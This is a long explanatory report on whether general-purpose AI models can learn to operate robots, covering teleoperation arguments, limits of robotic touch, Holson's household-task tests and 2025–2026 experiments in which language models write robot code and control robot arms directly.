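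In Epoch AI's results, respondents who expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. Benchmark forecasts therefore do little to settle when general AI will arrive, because people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about what they imply. Ege Erdil has expected general AI much later than Lifland largely because he thinks high benchmark scores are weaker evidence that it is close.

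AI can also do better on benchmarks than at work, as Naam found at OpenAI and Google. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of the researchers thought general AI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and 19.4% thought current methods were enough.

Revenue is a better guide to AI's usefulness than test scores, because customers pay for work they want done. Revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected, so it is hard to argue that AI is improving only on tests. But customers also pay for AI that does part of a job while a person does the rest, so revenue can grow quickly before AI can do the whole job.

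The proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore removes the main reason some people had for expecting general AI to take decades, which was that AI couldn't produce new ideas. It gives less reason to change forecasts of a long wait that were based on AI learning poorly on the job.

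## Could an AI that does remote work also run robots?

Most definitions of general AI leave out physical work. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) argues that this makes little difference, because an AI able to do every remote job could also learn to operate robots. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaking organisation Coefficient Giving, doesn't think today's AI is close to that level, but asks what would follow if it got there.

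People already do physical work by controlling machines remotely. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and others have since built underwater structures and performed surgery from a distance. People usually become passable at controlling an unfamiliar machine within hours and proficient within months.

An AI that did every remote job would have to do the work of mechanical engineers and animators, among others. For that it would need to reason about space, predict how objects move, control things in real time and keep learning on the job. A good machine operator needs the same skills. Binder concludes that such an AI could run the kinds of robots that people already teleoperate.

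Existing machines would then become much more useful. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. But programming an arm and fitting it into a production line can cost several times as much as the arm itself, so factories mostly use them for jobs that hardly vary. An AI that noticed a crooked part and adjusted the arm's movement would make many more jobs worth automating.

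Teleoperation is good evidence of what robot bodies can do. If a person can steer a robot through a job, the robot's body is capable of it and lacks only a system that can control it. In one demonstration, a remote operator wearing a headset used 1X's home robot, NEO, to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry. The robot was slow and clumsy, but this may be partly due to the controls, which let operators feel little of what the robot touches. Such demonstrations rarely include heavy work like digging or using power tools, so they don't show that today's general-purpose robots could do it.

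Some of what skilled workers know is also hard to pass on. Karvonen (2025) pointed out in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* that machinists learn from mentors and practice, and don't write down everything they consider when setting up a part. Programmers and lawyers leave a detailed record of their work in code and contracts, which AI can learn from. The leading models of April 2025 reasoned badly about how to make even a simple part.

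Binder answers that all skilled work depends partly on knowledge people can't put into words, so an AI that did every remote job would already be good at acquiring such knowledge. Once one copy had learned a trade, the others could have the same knowledge. This argument holds for the AI he has in mind, but learning on the job is one of the things today's models do worst.

### How much work needs a robot body?

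Binder also estimated how much of the labour in an industrial economy involves any physical work. He based the estimate on the jobs needed in a hypothetical economy that puts everything it makes into expanding itself, rather than on today's economy, where most people work in services.

His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) starts with the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. It adds the robots and chips that would replace each industry's workers, then calculates the mix of industries that would grow fastest. In that mix, construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Restaurants, schools and most consumer goods almost disappear.

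He then used O*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves, to break the remaining jobs into tasks. He weighted each task by the number of people who do it and sorted the tasks by what a machine would need in order to do them.

| Kind of task | Share of labour | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible remotely | Over half | None, or AI without a body |
| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% | Sensors, with AI at the controls |
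| Perception, such as reading instruments and measuring parts | 8% | Fixed sensors, or drones that carry them |
| Movement and dexterity in factories | About 16.5% | Robot arms and mobile robots |
| Movement and dexterity in the field, such as construction | About 10.5% | Rugged mobile machines with arms |
| Movement and dexterity in maintenance and repair | About 6% | Roughly human-shaped robots, or equipment that is easier to repair |

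Tasks that need movement and dexterity make up 33% of the total. Half of that manual work is in factories, where engineers control the layout and can remove much of the variation. Another 32% of it is in the field, and the remaining 18% is in maintenance and repair, which Binder considers the hardest because every breakdown is different.

Self-driving taxis, mining trucks and excavators already do some machine operation without general AI, though they still need human help. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) that Waymo's remote staff can tell a driverless taxi to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and that gig workers go out to close doors passengers leave open. An AI that did remote work could replace the remote staff, but closing the doors would still require a person or a robot.

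The breakdown depends on Binder's judgement in several places. Many tasks fit more than one category, and someone had to choose one for each. Inspecting a pipe is perception, for example, but it is also manual work if the inspector has to crawl under a machine to see it. Because he weights tasks by the number of people who do them, a task that takes ten minutes a week could count as much as one that fills the day. The split between factories, field and maintenance is also rough, because it goes by occupation and many factory workers repair machines too.

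Binder's conclusion that robots could do most of the manual tasks is another judgement. He assessed the construction tasks as a group, not one by one, and found them coarse and heavy enough for machines. That seems plausible for pouring concrete but less certain for joining buried pipes in a trench.

The choice of economy matters most, because an economy devoted to building more of itself doesn't need nurses, cooks or cleaners. The breakdown therefore leaves out much of the physical work that people would most like robots to do. Brooks reports that no robot can yet reliably help an elderly person with any task such as getting out of bed, washing or using the toilet. Robots could therefore run most of heavy industry and still be unable to help reliably with these tasks.

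### Brooks on touch

Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several kinds of industrial robot, doubts that robots will become dexterous soon. He argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, which robots lack and their makers are mostly not trying to give them.

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. They come in four types, which differ in how quickly they adapt to pressure and how large an area they cover. Some nerve endings detect the tiny vibrations of an object that is starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also have sensors that measure stretch and force.

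An experiment in Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden shows how much touch in the fingertips matters. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, she repeatedly failed to pick up a match, fumbled with it once she had one, and took four times as long. She could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles.

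When Brooks wrote the essay, Figure and Tesla were training humanoid robots largely on videos of people using their hands. A video shows how fingers move but not how hard they press, so he thought the companies were collecting the wrong data. He expected their approach to fail no matter how much video they gathered.

Supporters of the approach reply that AI learned to handle speech, images and language from huge amounts of data, without anyone explaining how. Brooks answers that engineers in all three fields first put the data into a form that suited the task. Speech recognition starts by cutting sound into short frames and separating the frequencies, using methods developed for telephone networks. Image recognition uses networks modelled partly on the visual systems of cats and monkeys. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

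He also doubts that robots are learning the right kind of skill. Standard training teaches a robot to choose a movement based on what its sensors detect at that moment. People seem to follow a plan, such as getting a match out of the box and then turning it the right way round, and to adjust each step by touch.

Robot hands are another problem. The parallel-jaw gripper, with two fingers that open and close, dates from the mid-1960s and is still the most common kind. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but none is strong and durable enough for industrial use, and none has much general dexterity. Brooks predicts dexterous hands won't be generally available before 2030 and hopes they will be by 2040.

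Other roboticists share Brooks's assessment of today's robots. Posa (2025), in *Physical Learning for Robotics*, judged that robots couldn't match even a toddler's dexterity, especially in manipulation. Brooks has a commercial interest in the question, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it doesn't build humanoids. But the evidence on human touch comes from decades of independent research.

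### Working without a human hand

Binder agrees that no robot hand comes close to a human one, but he thinks most industrial work doesn't need one that good. He notes that people farm and weld with a split hook, a cable-operated prosthesis with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Some people born without arms learn to paint or fly planes with their feet.

He also points out that people with numb fingers can still do a lot with their hands. They grip harder than necessary and fumble quick movements, but they can lift a brimming glass without spilling it. People whose fingers are permanently numb learn to guide their hands by sight.

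The match experiment supports both sides. Without feeling in her fingertips, the woman took four times as long to light the match, but she did light it. A robot working all 168 hours of the week at a quarter of a person's speed would do slightly more work than a person working 40 hours. So slowness would matter little in a job where the robot could work around the clock and a fumble did no damage.

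These examples are somewhat weaker than they look. The woman could still sense force in the rest of her arm, and a split hook passes some force back through its cable to the wearer's shoulder. The people in these examples also had human brains with years of practice controlling a body. The examples show that simple hands can do a lot under human control, but not that an AI trained on office work would control them as well as a person does.

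Binder's other reply is that the work can be changed to suit machines. A robot arm doesn't need a hand to hold a drill or a welding torch, because the tool can be bolted on. Automatic screwdriving stations already detect a crooked screw from the resistance as it turns, and other machines tape bundles or weld wires together. A person usually still has to feed them parts, but that takes much less skill than the job itself. A new factory could go further by using plugs that a machine can connect and parts that slide into place on guide pins.

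Brooks's objection is weaker for factories than for homes. He disputes the claim that humanoid robots will step into any human job without changes to the workplace, which would require something close to human dexterity. A company can avoid much of that difficulty by designing a factory for robots, but nobody will redesign every old building, boiler and kitchen.

### Holson's tests

Household tasks are one way to test how far simple grippers can go. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 of them in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five categories. A robot had to work autonomously, in a video without cuts, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson had.

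Holson works with Brooks and started from similar assumptions. The best robots learned by imitating hundreds of teleoperated demonstrations. They could fold towels with no sense of touch, little control of individual fingers and a precision of perhaps one to three centimetres. He chose tasks he thought would require better methods or hardware, such as using a key, turning a sock inside out and spreading peanut butter. He expected the hardest to take a year or more.

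The robotics company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within about three months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Its robots had simple grippers and no force sensors. Holson told the magazine that he had "wildly underestimated" what such machines could do.

The robots managed it with cameras on their wrists, close to the fingers. When a robot presses a knife into bread, the camera shows the knife tilting and the bread compressing, from which the AI can roughly estimate the force. A robot can therefore watch its own grip to recover some of the touch information that, as Brooks rightly says, an ordinary video of someone's hands leaves out.

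Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company adapted its existing vision-language-action model to the tasks, using under nine hours of data for most of them. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. Their hardware kept them from winning two of the gold medals, because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool.

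A medal requires only one successful video, so it doesn't show that a robot is reliable. If a robot notices its mistakes, it can try again. With a 52% chance of success per attempt, it would succeed within five tries about 97% of the time if the attempts were independent. But it can't retry with a broken egg, and a robot that fails because a sock is unfamiliar will probably fail again. Holson thinks that even a different table or different lighting could make these systems fail, and that each step towards handling more variety takes about ten times as much data.

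Robots later completed some of the remaining tasks. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era, also known as Robotera, peeled an orange using only its hands. It also beat Physical Intelligence's times for the key and sock tasks. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* describes the robot as fully autonomous.

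Holson has since set 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, including cooking a fried egg and sliding it onto a plate, hammering in a nail, putting a cover on a duvet and sorting five playing cards while holding them. Several need speed or strength, which the original tasks mostly didn't. He compares the best robots' dexterity to a three-year-old's.

In 2026, Binder described this set as still undone. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reported in August that humanoids broke sprint records but struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails. Physical Intelligence has released newer models since its December results, including π0.7 in April, so those results probably understate what its robots can do now. After robots completed the original tasks so soon, Holson cut his estimate of the wait for home robots from at least 15 years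 to at least six.

### Speed, cables and cramped spaces

Dexterous work requires fast reactions. When a cup starts to slip, a person tightens their grip in about a tenth of a second. The largest AI models take far longer to respond. Most remote work doesn't require much speed; an engineer designing a bracket, for example, can stop and think. Success at remote work is therefore little evidence that an AI can react fast enough for dexterous work.

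A general AI could leave fast movements to a smaller model, as several robot systems already do. Binder adds that a grasp lasts only a second or two, so a fleet of robots could practise it an enormous number of times. The AI could also help design and train the smaller model, since much of a robotics engineer's work can be done remotely. Training would still require data from real robots or from simulations accurate enough to replace them.

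Wire harnesses, the bundles of cables inside cars and other machines, are also hard to automate, because cables bend unpredictably and almost every harness is different. Machines can cut, strip and splice the wires, but people still do most of the assembly. No machine can lay out a whole harness, and laboratory robots are only starting to fit single wires into clamps. Binder hopes that AI models trained on video will get better at predicting how cables move. Until they do, an economy that built its own robots would need either people to wire many of them or robots with simpler wiring.

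Some repairs are harder still, such as when a mechanic has to reach behind a panel and connect a plug by feel. A robot's wrist cameras can't see the plug there, which makes this Brooks's strongest case. Force is less of a problem, because a robot can clamp itself to something solid before it pushes.

Companies can avoid many of these jobs by replacing a whole module and repairing the faulty one on a bench, as airlines and data centres already do. Older equipment often doesn't allow this. Binder guesses that robots would fail at a few per cent of all the tasks if companies tried to automate everything today, mainly blind repairs, loose cables and the most delicate handling, but he hasn't tested that figure. He says automation may lag longest in blind repair.

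People could do these jobs in the meantime. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes AI automating physical tasks after cognitive ones, and at first making factories more productive by directing human workers. An inexperienced worker could reach behind the panel while an AI explained which plug to look for.

### Does the definition assume the conclusion?

Steering a robot through a headset is a remote job. If an AI must be able to do every remote job to count as general AI, then general AI can operate robots by definition. Binder's argument would then be correct, but we would learn little about robotics from it, because any delay in learning to control robots would count as a delay in reaching general AI.

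If operating machines doesn't count as remote work, the argument is a prediction that skills from other jobs will carry over to it. Binder expects they will, because he thinks the hardest remote jobs require most of the abilities needed to run a machine. He accepts that an AI could in principle be excellent at programming and paperwork but unable to run a machine.

Physical Intelligence's experiment gives some reason to doubt this. The company also trained a standard vision-language model to do Holson's tasks. That model had previously been trained on images and text, but not on robot data. It completed none of the tasks and on average got 9% of the way through, compared with 72% for the company's own model. A few hours of practice were enough only for a model that had already been trained on a wide range of robot data.

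That standard model was far from general AI, so the result doesn't refute Binder. But it does show that general knowledge, such as what a sandwich is, doesn't give a robot motor skills, such as how to hold a knife.

Forecasters use weaker definitions than Binder's. Very few remote jobs involve operating a machine, so an AI could fail at all of those jobs and still automate the 95% of remote jobs that the AI Futures Project requires for TED-AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out physical tasks. An AI that meets either group's definition on the forecast date could therefore still have to learn to control a robot.

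## Is general AI progress already speeding up robotics?

Companies build general-purpose models mainly for work on computers, but since 2025 these models have also become much better at working with robots. They can write the software that connects a robot to a computer and directs where it goes. They can run the experiments engineers use to improve a robot's skills. They can also control a robot themselves, choosing each movement from camera images. A model may have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it may get a robot working in ten minutes but still be unable to pick up a cup with it.

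### Writing robot code

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day contest in August 2025. Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers, none of them a robotics expert, into two teams and asked each to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1, while the other had only the internet. After trying the manufacturer's controller, both teams had to connect a computer to the dog's camera and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances). They then had to write a program to steer the dog, track its position, detect the ball and finally make the dog fetch it on its own.

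On the four programming tasks that both teams finished, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other took 361. Claude helped most with connecting to the dog. The team without Claude gave up on the easiest method because it believed incorrect advice online, and it still had no connection by lunch. The organisers eventually gave it a hint. Once connected to the camera, the team without Claude was faster at writing a steering program and at tracking the dog's position.

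Ten months later, Anthropic gave the same four tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. The model finished in 9 minutes 35 seconds (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026, *Project Fetch: Phase two*). Opus 4.1 had failed when Anthropic tested it alone, because it got stuck connecting to the robot dog. Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models' robotics skills in between, and attributes the gain to general progress.

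The experiment measured how quickly a newcomer can get an unfamiliar robot working. An engineer who knew this robot would have lost far less time than either team. Two teams are also too few to reliably estimate how much Claude helps people. But the small number of teams can't explain the model's improvement from failing to connect to finishing all four tasks in under ten minutes.

Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot dog behind the ball to knock it back, but controlled the push badly. People steering by hand succeeded after some practice, because they could see the ball drift off course and correct for it. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched the ball. None of the tasks involved low-level control, such as deciding how each leg should move. Project Fetch is therefore good evidence that AI can help people start using robots, but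 not that it can give robots new physical skills.

### Running robotics research

Engineers who teach a robot a task do much of their work between its attempts, when they put the objects back, judge whether the robot succeeded and adjust the training program. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley handed most of this work to coding agents based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. They used real two-armed robots.

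People still help with the first stage. They record a few minutes of successful and failed attempts, and the agents use the recordings to write a program that recognises success. With human feedback, the agents also write programs that keep the robot within safe limits and put the objects back after each attempt.

After that, the agents work without human help. They run the current controller on the robot, check the results, and study the logs and video to find out what went wrong. They also read research papers for ideas. Then they change the training code or switch to a different training method, and test the robot again.

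With up to eight retries allowed, the agents reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into position, inserting pins into 4 mm holes and cutting a zip tie. A robot that succeeded on 40% of its tries would also reach 99% with eight retries if the tries were independent. They aren't quite independent, because the robot can respond to what went wrong the last time. Xiao and colleagues rightly argue that recovering from mistakes matters in real use, but a factory would also care how often the first try worked.

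More robots made the research faster. The agents needed about five hours to solve the block-pushing task with one robot, and about two hours with eight robots, each with its own agent. For pin insertion, the time fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The agents tested different ideas in parallel and copied each other's successful code.

Eight times as many robots made the block-pushing research only about 2.5 times as fast, and the total robot time rose from five hours to 16. The agents spent more time reading each other's results, which left the robots idle for longer. The agents' token use also grew faster than the number of robots.

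ENPIRE suggests that AI can take over much of the routine work of training a robot. On pin insertion, its AI agents reached a 100% success rate sooner than a leading method that relies on human help. Their notes on what they had learned helped other agents insert a graphics processor into a motherboard. In another experiment, an agent improved an existing vision-language-action model (VLA) by having the robot hover above an object before trying to grasp it.

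All of these tasks suit automation because a computer can tell whether the robot has succeeded and the robot can reset the scene. A robot can pull a pin out of a hole and start again, but it can't easily return a plastered wall to bare brick. Agents doing AI research face a similar limit, since they do best when they can check their own work. Robotics is further limited because a real robot can't run experiments faster than real time.

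### Controlling a robot directly

Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple tested general-purpose models at controlling robots directly (*On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, 2026). They used AMP1, a harness (software that connects a model to a robot). AMP1 gives the model camera images, distance estimates and functions for moving the gripper, but no ready-made skills for grasping, pushing or placing objects.

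The model writes a short program that lists gripper positions and when to reach each one. AMP1 rejects movements that are too fast or out of reach and carries out the rest. The model then uses new images to choose its next action.

In one task, the robot had to put a bowl on a plate, but the bowl lay upside down on a bin and was too wide to grip. In one attempt, the model slid the plate against the bin and pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate. Nobody had programmed this method or suggested it in the prompt.

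The Apple team tried 12 tabletop tasks nine times each, on three copies of the same robot arm. It compared AMP1, run by Claude Opus 5.5, with two specialist models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 (a VLA) and Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 Action, which also predicts how the scene will change. The team also compared the three systems on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tabletop tasks.

| Measure | AMP1 with Opus 5.5 | FLUX 3 Action | π0.5 |
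|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in 108 real trials | 104 | 49 | 30 |
| Average time per success | 280 seconds | 44 seconds | 62 seconds |
| RoboLab-120, normal instructions | 82.8% | 42.9% | 28.0% |
| RoboLab-120, vague instructions | 79.8% | 28.4% | 15.2% |

The real trials favoured AMP1 in some ways. When the arm sensed a collision and stopped, AMP1 could clear the error and carry on, but for the specialist models the trial ended. When Bagherieh and colleagues removed this ability, AMP1 succeeded in 94 trials instead of 104. Most of the difference came from packing cans into a bin, where its successes fell from nine out of nine to three. The fairer comparison is therefore 94 successes against the specialist models' 49 and 30, which still puts AMP1 far ahead.

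The five-minute limit on each trial also excluded the model's reasoning time. With that time included, AMP1's successful attempts took more than five minutes on average in four of the 12 tasks. Many of those attempts would have failed if the limit had included reasoning time.

AMP1's advantage also depended on the task. All three systems put a cube and a banana in a bowl nine times out of nine. The specialists did much worse when the instruction took more thought, such as putting every tool except the hammer in a bin, or when the robot had to push an object before grasping it. Much of AMP1's advantage therefore came from working out what to do. π0.5 is also an older model, from April 2025, but even Lakeside, the best specialist model on the RoboLab-120 leaderboard, scored only 51.0%.

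AMP1's results were better than those of Physical Intelligence's earlier experiment, in which a standard vision-language model failed all of Holson's tasks after a few hours of practice. Opus 5.5 is much more capable than that model, and AMP1 lets it calculate where the gripper should go and check the result before continuing. Most of Apple's tasks were also easier than using a key or turning a sock inside out. A model can apparently make up for missing motor skills by reasoning carefully, at least when nothing in the scene is moving.

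### Do better general models make better robot controllers?

The most direct evidence that general AI progress carries over to robotics is AMP1's score on RoboLab-120, which rose from 35.2% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 82.8% with Opus 5.5, a model released less than a year later. The arm, cameras, tasks and harness stayed the same, and neither model practised the tasks or saw demonstrations of them, so the gain didn't come from better hardware or training on the tasks. AMP1 would have ranked below the best specialists with Opus 4.5 but was far above them with Opus 5.5.

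Other tests of different models with the same harness also found improvements. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. *MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) had models choose simple commands, such as moving the gripper forward 12 millimetres, without writing code.

| Test | Weaker model | Stronger model |
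|---|---|---|
| RoboLab-120 (Bagherieh and colleagues) | 35.2% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 82.8% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| RoboDojo (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.9% (GPT-5.5) | 22.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| LIBERO-PRO, simulated arm tasks (Li and colleagues) | 66.7% (Qwen3.8-Flash-Next) | 83.3% (GPT-6 Sol) |

It is less certain that the gains came purely from general progress. AI companies may have started training their models on robot tasks or spatial puzzles. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it had made no special effort, but that was before Opus 5.5. Reports of GPT-6 Astra's skill with robots came out alongside the model, so OpenAI may have worked on that skill deliberately.

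AMP1 also suits strong models. The weakest model in Apple's tests scored 17.6 percentage points higher when the harness included ready-made routines for grasping and placing, while the four strongest models did worse with them. A harness that suited Opus 4.5 better might have narrowed the gap between the two Claude models, but probably wouldn't have closed it.

A better harness can matter as much as a better model. Another research team had tested Opus 5.5 on 30 of the RoboLab tasks with a harness called Astranomy, which limited the model to one small movement at a time and didn't let it run code. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 25.3% of attempts, compared with 84.7% on the same tasks with AMP1. Part of the recent progress in robot control therefore comes from engineers learning to connect the models to robots. Differences between harnesses don't affect the comparison between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5,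 since both used AMP1, but they do make results from different teams hard to compare. The roadmap *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) notes that even tests of Astra on RoboDojo differ in how much information the model gets about the task and how many actions it may take.

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), from the group Robocurve, is the broadest comparison on a real robot. It tested nine general-purpose models on six tasks, including stacking bowls, capping a pen and putting objects in a safe. Each model had 20 attempts at each task in every setting, with at most 40 actions per attempt, and earned partial credit for completing some steps.

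Among models released between July and October 2026, the best score doubled about every 54 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 36 to 60 days. The stronger models were better at positioning the gripper. GPT-5.6 Sol closed the gripper on nothing in 64% of its grasp attempts, compared with 32–39% for Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The stronger models also allowed better for the robot's flaws, such as an arm that sags slightly.

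That doubling time isn't a good basis for a long forecast. It is based on only four months of data, and the top score was already 48%, so it can double only once more. The models also rarely finished a whole task. In the hardest task, they stood one bottle upright in only 6 of 180 attempts, and never stood up two. GPT-6 Astra graded the attempts from video, though it was also one of the models tested. Still, a large improvement on real hardware in four months supports the evidence from simulation.

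### Where specialist models still lead

General-purpose models look less impressive on RoboDojo than in Apple's real trials. In September 2026, Astra's score of 22.5% was higher than those of all 40 specialist systems on the leaderboard, the best of which scored 19.3%. But Zhang and colleagues had told Astra what each task was and how the benchmark scored it, information the specialists hadn't received.

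Astra and the specialists were also good at different tasks, which the averages don't show. Astra solved an equation with objects on the table in 40% of attempts, while no specialist ever did. But it built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best specialist, and it never inserted tubes into a rack, which the best specialist did 59% of the time. In one attempt at the tower, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one. On tasks that required precision, it averaged 4%, while the best specialists reached about 20%.

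By early November, the top entry on RoboDojo's leaderboard, Q0-Preview, had reached 68.9%, while AMP1 with Opus 5.5 scored 26.4% without practice. General-purpose models were well behind the top score on RoboDojo, though they were well ahead on RoboLab. RoboDojo's tasks require two arms and often more precision than RoboLab's.

Bagherieh and colleagues let the model practice each task up to 48 times. They told it only whether each attempt had succeeded, and had it save notes and code for later attempts. With this practice, its success rate on new arrangements of the objects rose to 84.1%. In one task, based on mahjong, the model had to stand a tile at the end of a row, but it didn't know that the tile also had to be the right way up. It worked out this rule by comparing images from a successful attempt and a failed one, and its success rate rose from 10% to 100%.

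The 84.1% is somewhat generous because the researchers repeated the practice five times per task and kept the most successful version. But the model also improved when it attempted each of the 42 tasks only once and carried general lessons from one task to the next, after which it succeeded 57.6% of the time. Its score rose even on tasks it hadn't yet tried, so it was learning more than the solutions to particular tasks.

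Learning on the job is one of the main weaknesses of today's AI, so these results matter beyond robotics. They suggest that a model can learn a physical task from experience by keeping notes, without retraining. But the model practiced in simulation, where a clear signal showed whether each attempt had succeeded. A robot learning to repair boilers would rarely get such quick and reliable feedback.

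### From simulation to real robots

If skills learned in simulation worked equally well on real robots, AI could speed up robotics almost as much as it could speed up software research. It could run thousands of simulated attempts at once and use a real robot only for a final check. So far, attempts to transfer skills from simulation to real robots have had mixed results.

In ENPIRE, all three coding agents solved the block-pushing task in simulation, two of them within about two hours, but two of the three failed on the real robot. Friction and the block's movement varied much more between attempts on the real robot than in the simulator. The agents wrote rules for the robot to follow in this experiment, but for later tasks the researchers encouraged them to train neural networks as well, partly to handle this variation.

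Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*. They compared letting an AI control the robot throughout the task with an existing method, ASPIRE, in which an AI writes a program in advance, improves it in simulation and then adjusts it on the real robot. Both approaches used GPT-6 Astra.

| Task | Program in simulation | Program on the real robot | Astra in control on the real robot |
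|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling two pairs of parts | 25 of 25 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Assembling four pairs of parts | 20 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Building a pyramid of blocks | 25 of 25 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The programs probably failed because they couldn't handle surprises. When a tube fell over during one assembly, Astra tilted the gripper, picked the tube up again and checked that it was stable before continuing. A program could do the same only if its author had anticipated the problem.

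AMP1's success on real robots fits this explanation. Errors in camera calibration sometimes made the gripper miss its target. The model compared where the gripper appeared in the image with where it should have been, then corrected its later movements. Moving from simulation to hardware therefore seems easier for an AI that watches and adjusts as it works than for a program the AI writes beforehand.

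Direct control can also be dangerous. Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots after 33 recorded trials because Astra repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged the equipment, though nobody was hurt. Other teams reduced this risk with software that blocked or limited some movements. In Robocurve's tests, for example, the arm could move only a limited distance in each action. A simulated robot can break without consequence, so a high score in simulation doesn't establish that a model is safe to use on a real one.

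### The cost of thinking

AMP1 took 280 seconds per successful task, but its arm moved for only 69 of them. The model spent most of the rest reasoning. All three systems succeeded every time at putting a cube and a banana in a bowl. π0.5 took 26 seconds, FLUX took 30, and AMP1 took 182, with its arm moving for 44. If the model could reason instantly, AMP1's speed would be close to that of the two specialist systems.

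Reasoning time matters little for a bowl that stays where it is, but it makes objects in motion very difficult to handle. AMP1's model can't change a movement once it has begun, so it can't respond if an object starts to slip. The simulated tests hide part of this problem because the simulation pauses while the model reasons. On a real robot, long pauses can also cause mechanical trouble. In Robocurve's tests, Gemini 4 Argon sometimes left an arm stretched out so long that it overheated.

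Direct control can also be slow and expensive. In tests by Jia and colleagues, Astra succeeded in at least 80% of attempts on seven of eight types of task, including flipping dice and throwing objects at a target. But assembling four pairs of parts took 37 minutes on average and cost about $17 in AI usage. Folding a towel took 51 minutes and cost $24.

Better software has already reduced these costs. Jia and colleagues let Astra send several movements at once and reuse its measurements of where things were. The average time for the four-pair assembly fell to under eight minutes and the cost to about $4, and the robot succeeded in all five attempts. New models have helped too. In Robocurve's tests of models released over about two months, the highest speed rose 4.4-fold and the lowest cost fell 6.2-fold. However, the fastest model, a version of Astra, cost $4.51 per completed step, while the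 cheapest, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cost $0.38 but took more than four minutes per step.

Smaller models respond faster but make more mistakes. In a test by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next answered questions about a robot's situation in about 0.3 seconds, while Astra took almost nine seconds. But Astra chose the right kind of next action 60% of the time, and Qwen did so 36% of the time.

A company could get around this trade-off by having a large model teach a small one. Jia and colleagues collected 5,658 successful simulated runs by Astra and used them to train Qwen3.6, a much smaller model. On one set of new simulated tasks, Qwen3.6's success rate rose from 0.8% to 57.5%, compared with 70.6% for Astra. The large model in effect replaced the people who would otherwise have recorded demonstrations by teleoperation. The small model still has to reason through each task, so this training alone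 won't make it fast enough to catch a slipping cup. Engineers could use the same kind of data to train a faster specialist controller, but that controller would have to work on real robots as well as in simulation.

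## What in robotics would stay slow?

An AI company can test a new AI researcher by giving it experiments to run on a computer, but to test a new robot hand, someone has to build it, fit it to an arm and use it until something breaks. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that robotics would therefore speed up less than AI research, even if AI took over both. The essay also says that many accounts of an intelligence explosion have robots following soon afterwards without naming the specific problems AI would have to solve.

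How much testing slows robotics depends on what is being tested. In ENPIRE, coding agents improved the software of real robots within hours, whereas developing a new material for artificial muscles might take years of laboratory work. The dispute is largely about how many useful jobs robots could do with better software alone.

### Scarce data

Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but nobody had a similar stock of recorded robot movements. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, puts the shortfall at 100,000 years. In a talk abstract for NYU, he explains that this is roughly the amount of data used to train a large vision-language model, with the words and images converted into time.

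Generalist AI trained its GEN-1 model on half a million hours of real-world data, according to The Robot Report. That is only 57 years, but the company's previous model, released five months earlier, used 270,000 hours. If the data kept growing at that rate, it would reach 100,000 years in about five years.

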